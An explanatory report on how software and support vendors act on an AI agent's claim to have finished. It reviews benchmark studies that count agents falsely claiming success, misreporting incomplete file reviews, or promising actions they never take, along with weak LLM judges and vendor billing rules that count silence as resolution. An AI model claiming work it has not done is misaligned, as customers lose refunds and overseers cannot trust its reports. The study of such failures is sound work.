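# Next steps that rely on an AI agent's claim to have finished

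## How an agent's "done" sets off the next step

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out. Companies use agents to answer customers, repair code and investigate server faults. An agent finishes by signalling that its task is done, and other software and people act on that signal. They may close a support ticket, send an invoice or start a second agent. ITPro's *Helping the helpdesk* quotes a forecast by the research firm Gartner that agents will resolve 80% of common customer service issues without human intervention by 2029. If that happens, most of those cases will close before any employee has looked at them.

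A *completion claim* is any signal from an agent that its task is done. It can be a sentence, a value in a status field, a call to a "finish" tool, or just stopping, if the surrounding software treats a stop as a finish. A *downstream step* is an action that software or a person takes because a completion claim arrived. The *handoff* is the point at which responsibility for the next action passes from the agent to a workflow, a person or another agent.

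### The loop and how it ends

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes tools to it, which are functions such as "look up a booking" or "run this command". The model requests a tool by writing its name and inputs in a fixed format. An ordinary program, called the runtime, executes the request, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole history. This cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool.

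Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the manual for the company's agent-building kit, describes a short run in which a user asks for a fix to failing tests. The model first requests a test run, and three tests fail. It then reads two files. On the third turn it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Its fourth reply is plain text: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now." Because that reply contains no tool request, the runtime ends the loop and returns the text as the result.

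The closing sentence in this example is true, as the test output just before it proves, but the runtime does not check that output. If the model had written the same sentence right after reading the files, the loop would have ended the same way and returned the same result.

Loops also end for reasons that have little to do with the task. A developer can cap the number of turns or the money spent, the connection to the model can fail, and the model can reach its limit on output length or decline the request. Anthropic's software labels how each run ended, for example with `error_max_turns` when the run reaches the cap on turns. The label `success` means that the model "finished the task normally", which under the stopping rule means that it stopped requesting tools. Anthropic tells developers to check the label to learn whether the task succeeded or hit a limit, and a developer could easily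 take `success` to mean that the tests passed. OpenAI's *Running agents* gives the same stopping rule, a final answer with no more tool work, and treats a run that is waiting for a person's approval as paused and resumable from the same state.

### One refund, from last message to closed ticket

Suppose a travel company runs an agent inside Zendesk, a customer-support platform. A customer writes that her hotel cancelled her stay and asks for her $180 back. The agent looks up the booking, calls a refund tool, gets a reply that the payment service has accepted the request, and tells her that her refund is complete. That message contains no tool call, so the agent's loop ends.

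The company's own code takes the end of the run as its cue and sets the ticket's status field to "solved". This takes very little. The sample script in Zendesk's *Closing stale tickets with the Tickets API* does it with a single request, which carries the new status and a public comment and nothing about the underlying problem. (The script marks tickets solved because nobody has touched them for a while.)

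Zendesk then turns the change into an event, a structured message that other software can receive. According to Zendesk's *Ticket events*, a single action can trigger a sequence of events. Zendesk's *Webhook event types* directs developers to pass ticket activity to outside systems by connecting a trigger or automation (a rule with conditions) to a webhook (an automatic request to another system's web address). The travel company might have one rule that marks the case as settled in its accounts software and another that sends the customer a satisfaction survey.

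Finally, an automation closes the ticket, by default four days after its status becomes "solved", as Zendesk's *What is the difference between a solved ticket and a closed ticket* explains. If the customer replies before then, the ticket reopens. If they reply later, the old ticket stays closed and Zendesk creates a follow-up ticket.

After the agent's last message, nothing in this chain checked the booking or the payment. The company's code responded to the end of the loop, the rules responded to the status field, and the timer started when the status changed. If the payment service had rejected the refund an hour later, the ticket would still have closed on the fourth day unless the customer wrote in.

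### Four facts behind one "done"

When the ticket in this example turned to "solved", the single word stood for four separate facts:

1. The agent stopped.
2. The agent claimed completion.
3. The system of record shows the work. The *system of record* is the database or service whose state settles the question, here the company's bookings database.
4. The requester has what she needed.

Any of the first three can hold without the one after it.

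An agent can stop without claiming to have finished, as when it reaches its turn limit. The software behind GitHub's Copilot coding agent has separate signals for stopping and finishing, according to GitHub's *The agent loop*. It emits `session.idle` whenever the loop ends, but `session.task_complete` only if the model explicitly marks the task as complete. A model that answers a question and stops produces only `session.idle`. When Copilot works unattended and the loop ends without `session.task_complete`, the software sends the model a message in the user's place, telling it to keep going until it can finish the task and mark it complete. The message also warns the model not to mark the task complete while errors or open steps remain. That warning is the only safeguard in the exchange, since GitHub states that the software makes no hidden model calls to check completion.

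Other software treats stopping as finishing. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, read the source code of OpenHands, an open-source kit for coding agents, and found that any reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the current task. If a model pauses halfway to comment on its progress, the software therefore records the task as completed, even though the model never said it was. The code also has a `STUCK` status for runs that cannot proceed, which a separate detector assigns.

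An agent can also report a *false success*, claiming completion when the system of record shows otherwise. Wang and colleagues give an example from τ²-bench, a benchmark that tests agents on simulated customer service for a telecom company and a shop. The agent had to restore a customer's mobile data to an "excellent" speed, which the benchmark defines as 200 Mbps or more. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps when the model called the tool that means "done", and the runtime then stopped.

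The gap between the third fact and the fourth is harder to see, because the database looks right. In 20 of the telecom tasks on τ²-bench, the correct outcome includes a transfer to a human representative. Once the agent has made the transfer and the other conditions hold, the benchmark counts the task as complete, though the customer's phone still does not work. Wang and colleagues had the models tag each message to the customer with the stage the task had reached. After such transfers, the newest models often did not use the "completed" tag, and GPT-6 Astra used it at none of 18 checkpoints. The researchers think the models may have taken "completed" to mean that the customer's issue was resolved. If so, the models were marked wrong for applying the customer's standard. In the refund example, the same gap would appear if the payment went to a card the customer has since cancelled. The bookings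 database would show a refund, but she would not have the money. Closing the ticket at that point would be a *premature closure*, which means ending a ticket, incident, order or review while the need behind it remains unmet.

### What agent frameworks treat as the end

Most developers take the loop from a framework, a ready-made toolkit, rather than writing it themselves. The framework's stopping rule therefore determines which of the four facts their software responds to. Wang and colleagues examined what determines whether the loop continues after a turn in 17 frameworks, and where that signal comes from. They fixed the categories before collecting the data and required a primary source and a verbatim quotation for each entry.

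In 13 of the 17 frameworks, the loop stops on a signal that the model produces. In three, the framework determines when to stop from its own state. The last, CrewAI, documents a cap on iterations but no rule for normal completion, so the researchers left it undetermined.

The model signals that it has finished in different ways. Two of the 13 frameworks look for a marker in the text. CAMEL's loop ends when a message contains a set phrase announcing that the task is done, and AutoGen's tutorials use a similar keyword test. Six frameworks, including the kits from OpenAI and Anthropic, stop when a reply contains no tool call. Three give the model a tool for signaling that it has finished, such as `final_answer` in Hugging Face's smolagents, and stop when the model calls it. The documentation for MetaGPT and Mastra shows that the model decides when to stop but doesn't make clear how it signals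 this.

The other three frameworks do not themselves check the work. Semantic Kernel stops its loop after a fixed number of iterations, five by default, which prevents a runaway loop but does not show whether the task is done. LlamaIndex stops when the workflow returns a dedicated stop event, and Dify can stop when a condition comes true. A developer could make either the stop event or the condition depend on the bookings database, but neither framework requires this.

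The form of the signal also affects how runs fail. Where any reply without a tool call ends the turn, a model that makes a passing remark without calling a tool gives up control. Wang and colleagues tested this rule in a simulation with eight deployed models and 12 scenarios, each repeated six times. In 45.5% of the runs, the work stalled because the model wrote to the user when it should have acted, and the user had nothing to add. A second set-up, in which the model had to report its stage with a text marker, completed 13.0 percentage points fewer tasks. In that set-up, 22.7% of runs stopped because the marker was missing, and 1.6% stopped because the model declared completion too early. The two set-ups also gave the model different instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stopping rule. The results do suggest that a loop that depends on the model's signal can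 fail quite often because the signal is missing or accidental, even when the model makes no false claim.

Wang and colleagues chose the 17 frameworks to cover the field, not at random, so their count of 13 does not estimate the share of all working agents that stop this way. Defaults also change, and some frameworks offer more than one rule. LangGraph, which the researchers count among the 13 for its prebuilt agent, also lets developers write the stopping condition into the program. Developers can add their own checks too. Anthropic's kit, for example, can run a developer's code when the agent finishes, and the company lists validating the result as a common use. Still, the researchers also read the source code of five runtimes that ship inside products for voice, home automation and coding, including OpenHands, and in all five, tool calls determine whether the agent stops.

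### What the next step does, and whether anyone can undo it

Most of the harm from an agent's wrong completion claim comes from the steps it triggers, and some of those steps can be undone much more fully than others.

| What the step does | Example | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops watching | A ticket leaves the queue; an alarm goes silent | Someone can start watching again, but nobody saw what happened in between |
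| Deletes or locks | A test server disappears; a ticket closes for good | A lock may have an override; a deletion needs a backup |
| Informs | The customer reads that her refund is complete | The company can send a correction, but she may already have acted on the first message |
| Bills | An invoice goes out | A credit note reverses the charge, at some cost in work and goodwill |
| Summons a person | An engineer's phone rings at night | The engineer can go back to bed; the lost sleep stays lost |
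| Starts another agent | A second agent begins work on the result | Someone can halt the second agent, but must then undo its actions one by one |

A step that is reversible at first can become irreversible later. In Zendesk, a reply reopens a solved ticket, but once the ticket has closed, nobody can reopen it, and only administrators can edit it, in a limited set of fields. A company can set solved tickets to close automatically after anywhere from one hour to 28 days. *Zendesk Ticket Basics*, the software company GitLab's guide for its support staff, gives the period as seven days and describes a label that staff can attach to a ticket to prevent the automatic closure.

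Reopening the ticket also does not undo the other downstream steps. Inkeep, which sells AI agents for customer support, explains how to connect its product to Zendesk so that an event such as a solved ticket reaches an agent within seconds. If the travel company used such a connection, the second agent could have updated the customer's account and written to the hotel long before the customer noticed that her money was missing. Her reply would reopen the ticket but would not recall the letter to the hotel.

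Steps that stop the monitoring are probably worse than they look in the table. Anyone can turn an alarm back on, but the alarm or queue is how someone would have noticed that the agent's claim was wrong. Once it goes quiet, every other step in the table has longer to do damage.

### The end-to-end argument

Network engineers have dealt with a related problem. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) asked which functions belong inside a communication network and which belong in the programs at either end. One of their examples was the delivery receipt. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a packet to the sender whenever it delivered a message to the target computer. The packet helped to control congestion, but it was of little use to application programs because it didn't show whether the target computer had acted on the message. The computer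 could crash before doing so. Application programs needed an acknowledgement that meant "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the application at the far end could send that.

Saltzer and colleagues illustrate the argument with a file transfer from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may return bad data, a program may miscopy it, the network may drop a packet, and either machine may crash. They prefer a check at the end to reinforcing every stage. The program at B writes the file to disk, reads it back, computes a checksum (a short number derived from the contents, which will almost certainly differ if the contents do) and sends it to A for comparison with the original's. The file transfer program declares the transfer complete only if the two match. This check catches errors from every stage, so the program needs it however good the network becomes, and a better network only reduces the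 number of retries.

They also describe a case at M.I.T. where programmers assumed that transmission was reliable because the network computed a checksum on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined one local network to another. But the checksum did not cover data while it sat in a gateway's memory, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. Many of an operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly, and the swaps corrupted some of them. The owners had to compare the corrupted files by hand with old listings.

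Much of this carries over to agents. In the refund example, the payment service's "accepted", the label `success` and the status "solved" are all delivery receipts, which show only that one stage passed something to the next. To find out whether the refund happened, someone or something has to read the bookings database afterwards, just as the program at B reads its file back from the disk. A more reliable model, like a more reliable network, makes errors rarer, but the check at the end still has to catch the ones that remain.

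The check may not always be worth the effort, and Saltzer and colleagues do not insist on it everywhere. They note that telephone exchanges made no special provision to recover a single lost call, because the caller would probably dial again if it mattered. Zendesk similarly relies on the customer when it allows four days for a reply. This is less reliable for a refund, because a customer who has read that her refund is complete may not look at her bank statement for weeks, while a caller hears at once that the line has gone dead.

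The analogy fails in at least one important respect. An agent's closing message has the form recommended in the 1984 paper, since it comes from the far end and amounts to "I did it". In a conventional program, the developer can place the line that sends this acknowledgement after the code that does the work, so that it runs only if the work succeeded. A language model can generate the sentence whether or not the action took place, so the message is no stronger evidence of completion than a delivery receipt, which shows only that the request arrived.

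Retries also differ in their risk. Computer A can resend its file and lose only time, but an agent that repeats a refund may pay the customer twice. Saltzer and colleagues explain that the network treats a request an application repeats by mistake as new, so the application has to recognise its own duplicates. An agent system needs similar protection before "check and retry" is safe for payments.

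Saltzer and colleagues call their argument a guideline and warn that identifying the ends takes care. For example, the network can let a damaged packet through in a live telephone conversation, because the listener can ask the speaker to repeat a sentence. A recorded message needs more accuracy because the listener has no one to ask. For a file, a checksum is enough. For a refund, the end might be the bookings database, the customer's bank account or the customer. A check against the database shows whether the company recorded the refund, and the bank can confirm that the money arrived. Only the customer can tell the company whether the refund was what she needed, and she may not write back.

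## How often a simulated service agent's claim to have finished is false

A company that runs a live service agent rarely learns how many of the agent's completion claims are false, because it would have to check every closed ticket. In a benchmark, a program can check every run, because the developers write the tasks and know what the database should contain at the end. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) counts false successes on two benchmarks. The larger set covers 9,876 runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the customer-service simulation that Wang and colleagues also used.

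Advani's headline figures give the share of failed runs that ended in a claim of success. A workflow that receives "done" has no information about which runs failed, so the relevant figure there is the share of completion claims that are false. By Advani's counts, that share is about 7% on τ²-bench, though it varies a great deal between settings.

### How τ²-bench determines what happened

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) has 50 airline tasks about bookings and refunds, 115 retail tasks about orders and returns, and 114 telecom tasks about faults on a customer's phone. The agent is a language model with a policy document and tools that read or change a database. A second language model plays the customer from written instructions. After an airline or retail conversation, software compares the database with the expected one. After a telecom conversation, it runs small tests on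 the final state, such as whether the phone has service. A run scores 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise.

A run can fail even when the record is correct. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) says that airline and retail runs pass only if the agent also gave the customer all the required information. An agent could make every change correctly, leave out a required flight time, and fail. Advani treats every failing score as a wrong end state, so some of the false successes may be runs in which the agent only left out information.

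### Sorting the failures

Advani took the runs from the benchmark's public leaderboard. The models, which include Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, succeeded in 8,146 runs and failed in 1,730.

Advani sorted the failures by comparing each agent's last message with two lists of text patterns. The first list contains claims, such as "successfully", "has been", "you're all set" and the word "refund" followed by a dollar amount. The second contains admissions and handovers, such as "I cannot", "shall I proceed" and a transfer to a human agent. A message that matched only the first list counted as a false success, and one that matched only the second counted as an *honest failure*, a failed task in which the agent says it failed or passes the task on. Messages that matched both lists or neither were ambiguous. There were 616 false successes (36% of failures), 753 honest failures (44%)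 and 361 ambiguous cases (21%).

The patterns are crude. "Your flight has been delayed" would match the claims list, and an agent that stops at "shall I proceed?" counts as honest, although the conversation may have ended before it could continue. Still, a person who read 200 of the failed runs confirmed the labels on 92 of 100 false successes and 91 of 100 honest failures. The reader judged what the agent had claimed, not whether the benchmark had marked the run correctly, and saw none of the ambiguous cases.

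### From a share of failures to a share of claims

Suppose that every successful run ended with a completion claim. The share of claims that were false is then:

616 / (8,146 + 616) = 7.0%

The assumption probably makes the share slightly too low, since Advani applied the patterns only to failures and some successful runs may have ended with a plain goodbye. If a tenth of the successes ended without a claim, the share would rise to 7.8%. The ambiguous cases matter more, because if all 361 were false claims too, the share would be 977 out of 9,123, or 10.7%.

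The same calculation works for each domain. Advani gives rounded percentages for airline and retail, so those counts may be off by a few.

| Domain | Successes | False successes | False share of claims | Same, if every ambiguous case was a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,404 | about 177 | 11% | 15% |
| Retail | 3,134 | about 424 | 12% | 17% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 15 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
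| All | 8,146 | 616 | 7.0% | 10.7% |

The overall rate of 7% isn't typical of any of the three domains. It is low because telecom accounts for 44% of the successes but only 2% of the false successes. A company whose agent handles bookings or orders would do better to plan for about one false claim in nine.

The models also differed widely. False successes made up 13% of failures by GPT-5.2 and 79% of failures by Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For the two Anthropic models, the share was between 30% and 35%. These are again shares of failures, and calculating the share of claims that were false would require each model's number of successes.

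### Errors in the marking

Some of the 616 false successes may be true claims that the benchmark marked wrongly. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audited the original τ-bench, from which τ²-bench took its airline and retail tasks. In one retail task, the answer key called for exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent that followed the policy, exchanged the item for a different version and said so would have failed. The researchers estimate that such errors capped scores at roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail, and report that the errors persisted in τ²-bench. Princeton HAL's agent leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, lists 24 of the 50 original airline tasks as having known problems.

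The cap cannot have applied in full to Advani's airline runs, because 78% of them passed, but it could have in retail. Eight per cent of 4,029 runs is about 320. If all of those runs had ended in a correct action and a true claim, only about 100 false successes would remain, and the false share in retail would fall from 12% to about 3%. That is an extreme case, but it shows how much the result depends on the answer keys. Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since corrected tasks in all three domains, as it explains in *𝜏³-Bench*.

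The simulated customers also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each conversation in a sample, and found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline, 12% of retail and 6% of telecom conversations. If the customer asks for the wrong thing, and the agent does it and reports it truthfully, the run still looks like a false success.

Other errors make the 7% too low, because a run that passes may also contain false statements. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) uses the term *corrupt success* for a run that reaches the correct end state even though the agent broke a rule, misinformed the customer or ignored part of the request. It reports such violations in 27% to 78% of the runs counted as successes when GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 were tested on τ-bench, depending on the model and domain. Without those runs,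 Mistral's success rate in retail fell from 68% to 16%.

Many of these violations are misquoted policies or made-up prices, and most are not false completion claims. But in the airline runs that Cao and colleagues checked by hand, mismatches between what the agent said it did and what it did made up 19% of GPT-5's violations, 15% of Mistral's and 2% of Kimi's. GPT-5 repeatedly agreed to carry out an action after the customer confirmed it, then never made the tool call. Occasionally the simulator was at fault because the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message. The agent then had no turn left to act, and the run passed by accident. Advani's successes come from different models and a later version of the benchmark, so the 27% to 78% range does not directly apply to them.

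### A much higher rate in AppWorld

Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, where agents write code to do everyday tasks in simulated apps. *ProST* (2025) describes nine of these apps, including versions of Amazon, Gmail and the payment service Venmo, backed by 101 database tables. An AppWorld agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, and programmed tests then check the databases. This count avoids the weakness of the text patterns because nobody has to interpret the agent's wording.

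The public results contain 8,190 runs of four agent designs with four older models (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder). In 3,120 runs the agent stopped without writing a status. Two of the designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs where they wrote a status, so Advani excluded them as uninformative. A company that connected a workflow to either design would have received a success signal from every run that reported a status, whatever the outcome.

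The other two designs produced 1,879 failed runs with a status, and in 1,425 of them (76%) the status was "success". This is Advani's headline figure for AppWorld. Counting all runs of these two designs, the status was "success" 2,014 times, so 71% of their completion claims were false.

The agents falsely claimed success in 36% of their failures on τ²-bench and 76% in AppWorld, roughly double the rate. The share of all success claims that were false rose tenfold, because the agents also succeeded less often in AppWorld. True claims outnumbered false ones by 13 to 1 on τ²-bench, while false claims outnumbered true ones by more than 2 to 1 in AppWorld. The share of an agent's success claims that are false therefore depends as much on the difficulty of its work as on its honesty about failure, and a company cannot apply a figure measured on easy tickets to hard ones.

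### Why telecom had so few false claims

False successes made up 45% of failures in airline and 47% in retail, but 3%, or 15 cases, in telecom. Advani points to a difference in what the customer can do. The airline or retail customer has no tools and learns about the database only from the agent. The telecom customer holds the phone and has 15 tools to read its state and 15 to change it. If the agent wrongly says that mobile data works again, the customer can check the phone and correct the agent.

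This is plausible, and it would matter for the design of handoffs, but Advani presents it as a hypothesis. Only one of the three domains, telecom, gives the customer tools, and it also differs from the others in that its scoring uses tests instead of a full database comparison, its simulated customer makes fewer mistakes, and some of its tasks require a transfer to a person. The text patterns could also have missed claims in telecom, since many of the patterns concern reservations, orders and refunds. "Your data is working again" matches neither list of patterns and would count as ambiguous. But missed claims can't account for the whole gap. Even if every ambiguous telecom case were a false claim, the share of telecom failures with a false claim would reach only 21%, less than half the airline figure.

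A better test would keep the tasks the same and remove the customer's tools. Barres and colleagues came close to this when they ran the telecom tasks with no customer and gave the agent all the tools. The agent succeeded more often, but they did not count false claims.

### Asking another model to judge

Live systems have no answer key, so many developers ask a second language model to judge from the record of a run whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five of these judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on about 95 runs where the agent's claim of success was false and 105 where it was true. Each judge gave every run a suspicion score.

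Each judge's score was its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen true one. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best score was 0.64, from Sonnet 4.5. When told to check five concrete criteria, no judge scored above 0.58. When given the benchmark's own specification of the task, with the expected actions, Sonnet scored 0.63.

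Advani's explanation is that the judges take confident language as evidence of completion. Sonnet did better without the agent's final message (0.64) than with it (0.58). On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated false successes, which ended in confident claims, as more complete than honest failures by 0.27 to 0.36, although the tasks had failed in both groups. When an agent writes "I cannot process this", a judge can easily tell that the task failed. A false success contains no such admission, so the judge has to compare the tool calls with the request, which these judges did poorly.

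Cao and colleagues got better results from a judge on a related question. They gave GPT-5 the policy, the correct answer and the whole conversation, and asked it to look for particular kinds of violation. When they checked its airline findings by hand, they confirmed 94% to 95% of them. That figure is precision, the share of flagged runs that were flagged correctly, so it doesn't show how many violations the judge missed. High precision is also easier to reach when violations are common, as they were there. The result still suggests that a stronger model asked narrower questions might beat the 0.64 in Advani's test, where none of the five judges is a current model.

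### What a simple classifier catches

Advani also trained much simpler programs on labelled runs. They count words and pairs of neighbouring words, give more weight to the rarer ones, and learn which combinations go with false success. They reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

A company could use the classifier to hold back the most suspicious claims for a person to check. In a batch of 1,000 claims at the τ²-bench average, about 70 are false. Advani's results at three settings work out as follows:

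| Claims held for checking | False claims caught | True claims held up | False claims missed | False share of what goes through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36 | 14 | 34 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 200 | 62 | 138 | 8 | 1.0% |

At the middle setting, where the classifier flags 10% of claims, half of the held claims are true, and 20 false claims still trigger the next step. The best judge does far worse on the same batch. At the threshold Advani reports, it would hold about 80 claims and catch about 9 of the 70 false ones. Its published precision of 58% is higher than the classifier's 50%, but that figure appears to come from the test sample, in which nearly half the claims were false.

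The classifier's figures are probably optimistic for a new deployment. When Advani split the runs at random, so that the same tasks appeared in training and testing, the AUROC was 0.94. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.94 corresponds to a catch rate of about 50 in 70, and an AUROC of 0.83 to about 31 in 70.

The mixture of domains may also raise the classifier's score. Nearly half of the true successes are telecom conversations and almost none of the false ones are, so a program that only recognised talk about phones would score about 0.71. The classifiers scored only 0.66 to 0.70 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, the simplest classifier's score rose to 0.83. A company would have to check its own database to produce those examples.

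For AppWorld, Advani reports scores of 0.95 for the classifier and at most 0.54 for the judges, but these scores are weak evidence of how well either catches false claims, because every run in that comparison had failed. The classifier learned to separate runs in which the agent wrote "success" from runs in which it wrote "fail", which the status field already shows. A perfect judge would have marked every run as failed and scored 0.5.

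### Why agents claim work they have not done

Some false claims are probably ordinary mistakes about the state of the database. Cuadron and colleagues compared the number of state-changing actions, such as cancellations and refunds, in each τ-bench run with the number in a correct run. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each extra or missing state-changing action cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing look-up cut them by 19%. Part of that difference is expected, because a missing cancellation leaves the database wrong and a redundant search does not. The researchers also report that errors grow as conversations lengthen and agents act on out-of-date information. Such an agent may end with a false claim that is consistent with all the information it used.

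That explanation fits less well when the agent never tried to make the change. In AppWorld, the strongest signs of a false success were repeated look-ups, such as reading the same Venmo transactions several times before writing "success". On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure.

Habits of phrasing may explain some of these cases. Customer-service conversations usually end with a sentence such as "your refund has been processed", and a model trained on a lot of text will tend to produce that ending. When Qwen3-Max-Thinking falsely claimed success, its written reasoning was long, but Advani found that the model argued that the action should have worked and did not check whether it had. Phrasing can't explain every case, because AppWorld agents write a one-word status instead of a closing message.

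Training may also reward models for appearing to succeed. In reinforcement learning, developers strengthen whatever behaviour a grader scores highly. If the grader sees only the agent's report, a convincing account of a failed task can score as highly as a real success. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that this kind of training makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. This could help explain why models differ so much on the same τ²-bench tasks, but so could other differences in training or in the instructions each leaderboard entrant used. Advani's data cannot separate these causes. That would require training one model twice, first with rewards based on the report and then with rewards based on the database, and counting the false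 claims from each version.

### Newer models and harder work

The models in Advani's τ²-bench set all have successors. Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench*, an entry in a database of AI test results, marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning the best models now score too close to the top for it to separate them. With so few failures, the share of false claims on these tasks should be lower than 7%, and marking errors will account for more of the claims still counted as false.

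Newer models still make false claims in other kinds of work. When Smyth and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 on file reviews, the agents explicitly claimed full coverage in 53% of the reviews they had left incomplete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69% of the collected unfaithful claims as overstatements of success.

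Harder service tasks would again raise the share of success claims that are false. In Sierra's newer banking domain, the agent must search 698 documents for the right procedure, and its score depends on the resulting database changes. At the domain's release, the best model, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks. If it claimed success in 13% of its failures, as it did in Advani's data, 100 banking tasks would yield 25 true claims and about 10 false ones, so 28% of its claims would be false. At 36%, the average for all eight model families, false claims would outnumber true ones. Both estimates assume that agents misreport failed banking tasks as often as failed airline, retail and telecom tasks. Sierra's announcement doesn't include the rate for banking.

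## Support tickets closed because the customer went silent

Support platforms generally judge whether a deployed AI agent succeeded from the conversation alone, without checking the database as a benchmark would. That is easy when the customer writes "that worked, thanks", but many customers read the agent's answer and never write again. Several vendors count this silence as a success, and some charge for it.

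### The rules at three vendors

Intercom sells a support agent called Fin. In *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, Sher writes that the company counts a conversation as resolved if, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory (a "confirmed resolution") or leaves without asking for more help (an "assumed resolution"). A reply such as "Ok thanks" is enough to confirm. For companies that run Fin on another vendor's help desk, Fin's pricing page sets the wait for an assumed resolution at 24 hours after the last answer. Intercom charges $0.99 for either kind of resolution.

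Intercom counts a customer's silence as a resolution only if Fin gave an actual answer. If Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replies, Intercom counts no resolution and charges nothing. A customer who leaves frustrated with the answer still counts as an assumed resolution, unless Fin detected the frustration and passed the conversation to a person.

Intercom may charge for a conversation even when the customer has asked for a person. Companies can set Fin to collect information from a customer who makes this request. If the customer then goes quiet, Sher explains, Intercom still marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. This conflicts with Intercom's promise, elsewhere on the same page, not to charge when a customer explicitly asks for a human agent at any point.

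Zendesk changed its reporting in May 2026, and its *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) divides automated resolutions into two tiers. A resolution is "contained" if the agent handles a meaningful request without human involvement or follow-up, and "verified" if additional signals also confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, and its own language model does the verifying, as it explained in an announcement a few weeks earlier (Zendesk, 2026). A conversation can count as an automated resolution once the agent has recognised the type of request and sent a response.

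Zendesk's waiting period depends on the product. According to its *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which describes the rules before the May change, Zendesk counted a conversation with a standard messaging agent as resolved after 72 hours of inactivity if a model found the response relevant. For advanced messaging agents, the model evaluated the transcript two hours after the first message by default, and a company could extend this to 72 hours. Candace Marshall, a vice president at Zendesk, advertised a "generous 72-hour resolution window" in April 2026 without mentioning the shorter default.

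HubSpot, which sells marketing and customer-service software, also waits 72 hours, but without a model's assessment. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, a conversation counts as resolved if the agent has shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset, and the visitor doesn't trigger a handover to a person within 72 hours of their last message. The visitor triggers a handover by explicitly asking for a person or by activating a phrase or guideline that the company has set up. If an employee takes over without such a request, the conversation can still count as the agent's resolution.

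| Vendor | How long the silence lasts | What else the rule requires | If the customer comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | Until the customer leaves; 24 hours on other vendors' help desks | Fin gave an answer | Intercom withdraws the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation |
| Zendesk | 72 hours, or two hours by default for advanced messaging agents (rules of March 2026) | A language model approves the transcript before Zendesk charges | Zendesk says that it doesn't count the same issue twice within 72 hours |
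| HubSpot | 72 hours | The agent shared a source or performed an action | The first resolution stands, and HubSpot can count another |

Other vendors use similar rules. Gorgias counts an interaction as automated if the customer needs no human agent within 72 hours. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* describes a language-model judge that decides whether the agent resolved the conversation. Atlassian's agent is free for now, but the company plans to charge per resolution.

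As documented, none of these rules checks the system of record. A model reading the transcript can detect that the agent dodged the question, but not whether a refund reached the bank. The judges Advani tested worked from similar records and were poor at recognising false claims.

### One refund question under all three rules

Suppose the travel company's customer has been promised her $180 refund, but the payment service has rejected it and no one has noticed. On Monday at 9:00 she opens a chat and asks when the money will arrive. The agent replies that refunds take five to seven business days and links to the help page. She closes the chat and waits. The seventh business day is Wednesday of the following week.

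The three vendors' timers would run as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday, 11:00 | Zendesk's model judges the transcript, under the March default for advanced agents |
| Tuesday, 9:00 | Fin, running on another vendor's help desk, earns an assumed resolution |
| Thursday, 9:00 | HubSpot marks the conversation as resolved |
| Friday, 9:00 | Zendesk sets the ticket to "solved", if the agent has not already done so |
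| Following Tuesday | Zendesk closes the ticket |
| Following Wednesday | The seventh business day passes and the money has not arrived |

All of these timers run out before she has any reason to complain. If she phones the company the following Thursday, Intercom's charge stands because she has not returned to the same conversation. HubSpot's status does not change, and Zendesk's ticket is already closed.

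At Zendesk, the charge depends on whether a model approves the conversation. It could well do so, because the conversation would contain a relevant, polite answer and no complaint. Even if it did not, the conversation would appear to meet the definition of a contained resolution and would still raise the agent's reported success rate.

Marshall used almost the same exchange as an example of what other vendors wrongly count as resolved. In both versions, the customer asks about a refund and learns only the standard processing time, and the conversation ends without confirmation that anyone issued the refund. Four weeks after Marshall's article, Zendesk began to include contained resolutions in its headline rate. In Zendesk's defense, it does not charge for them.

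### What follows from "resolved"

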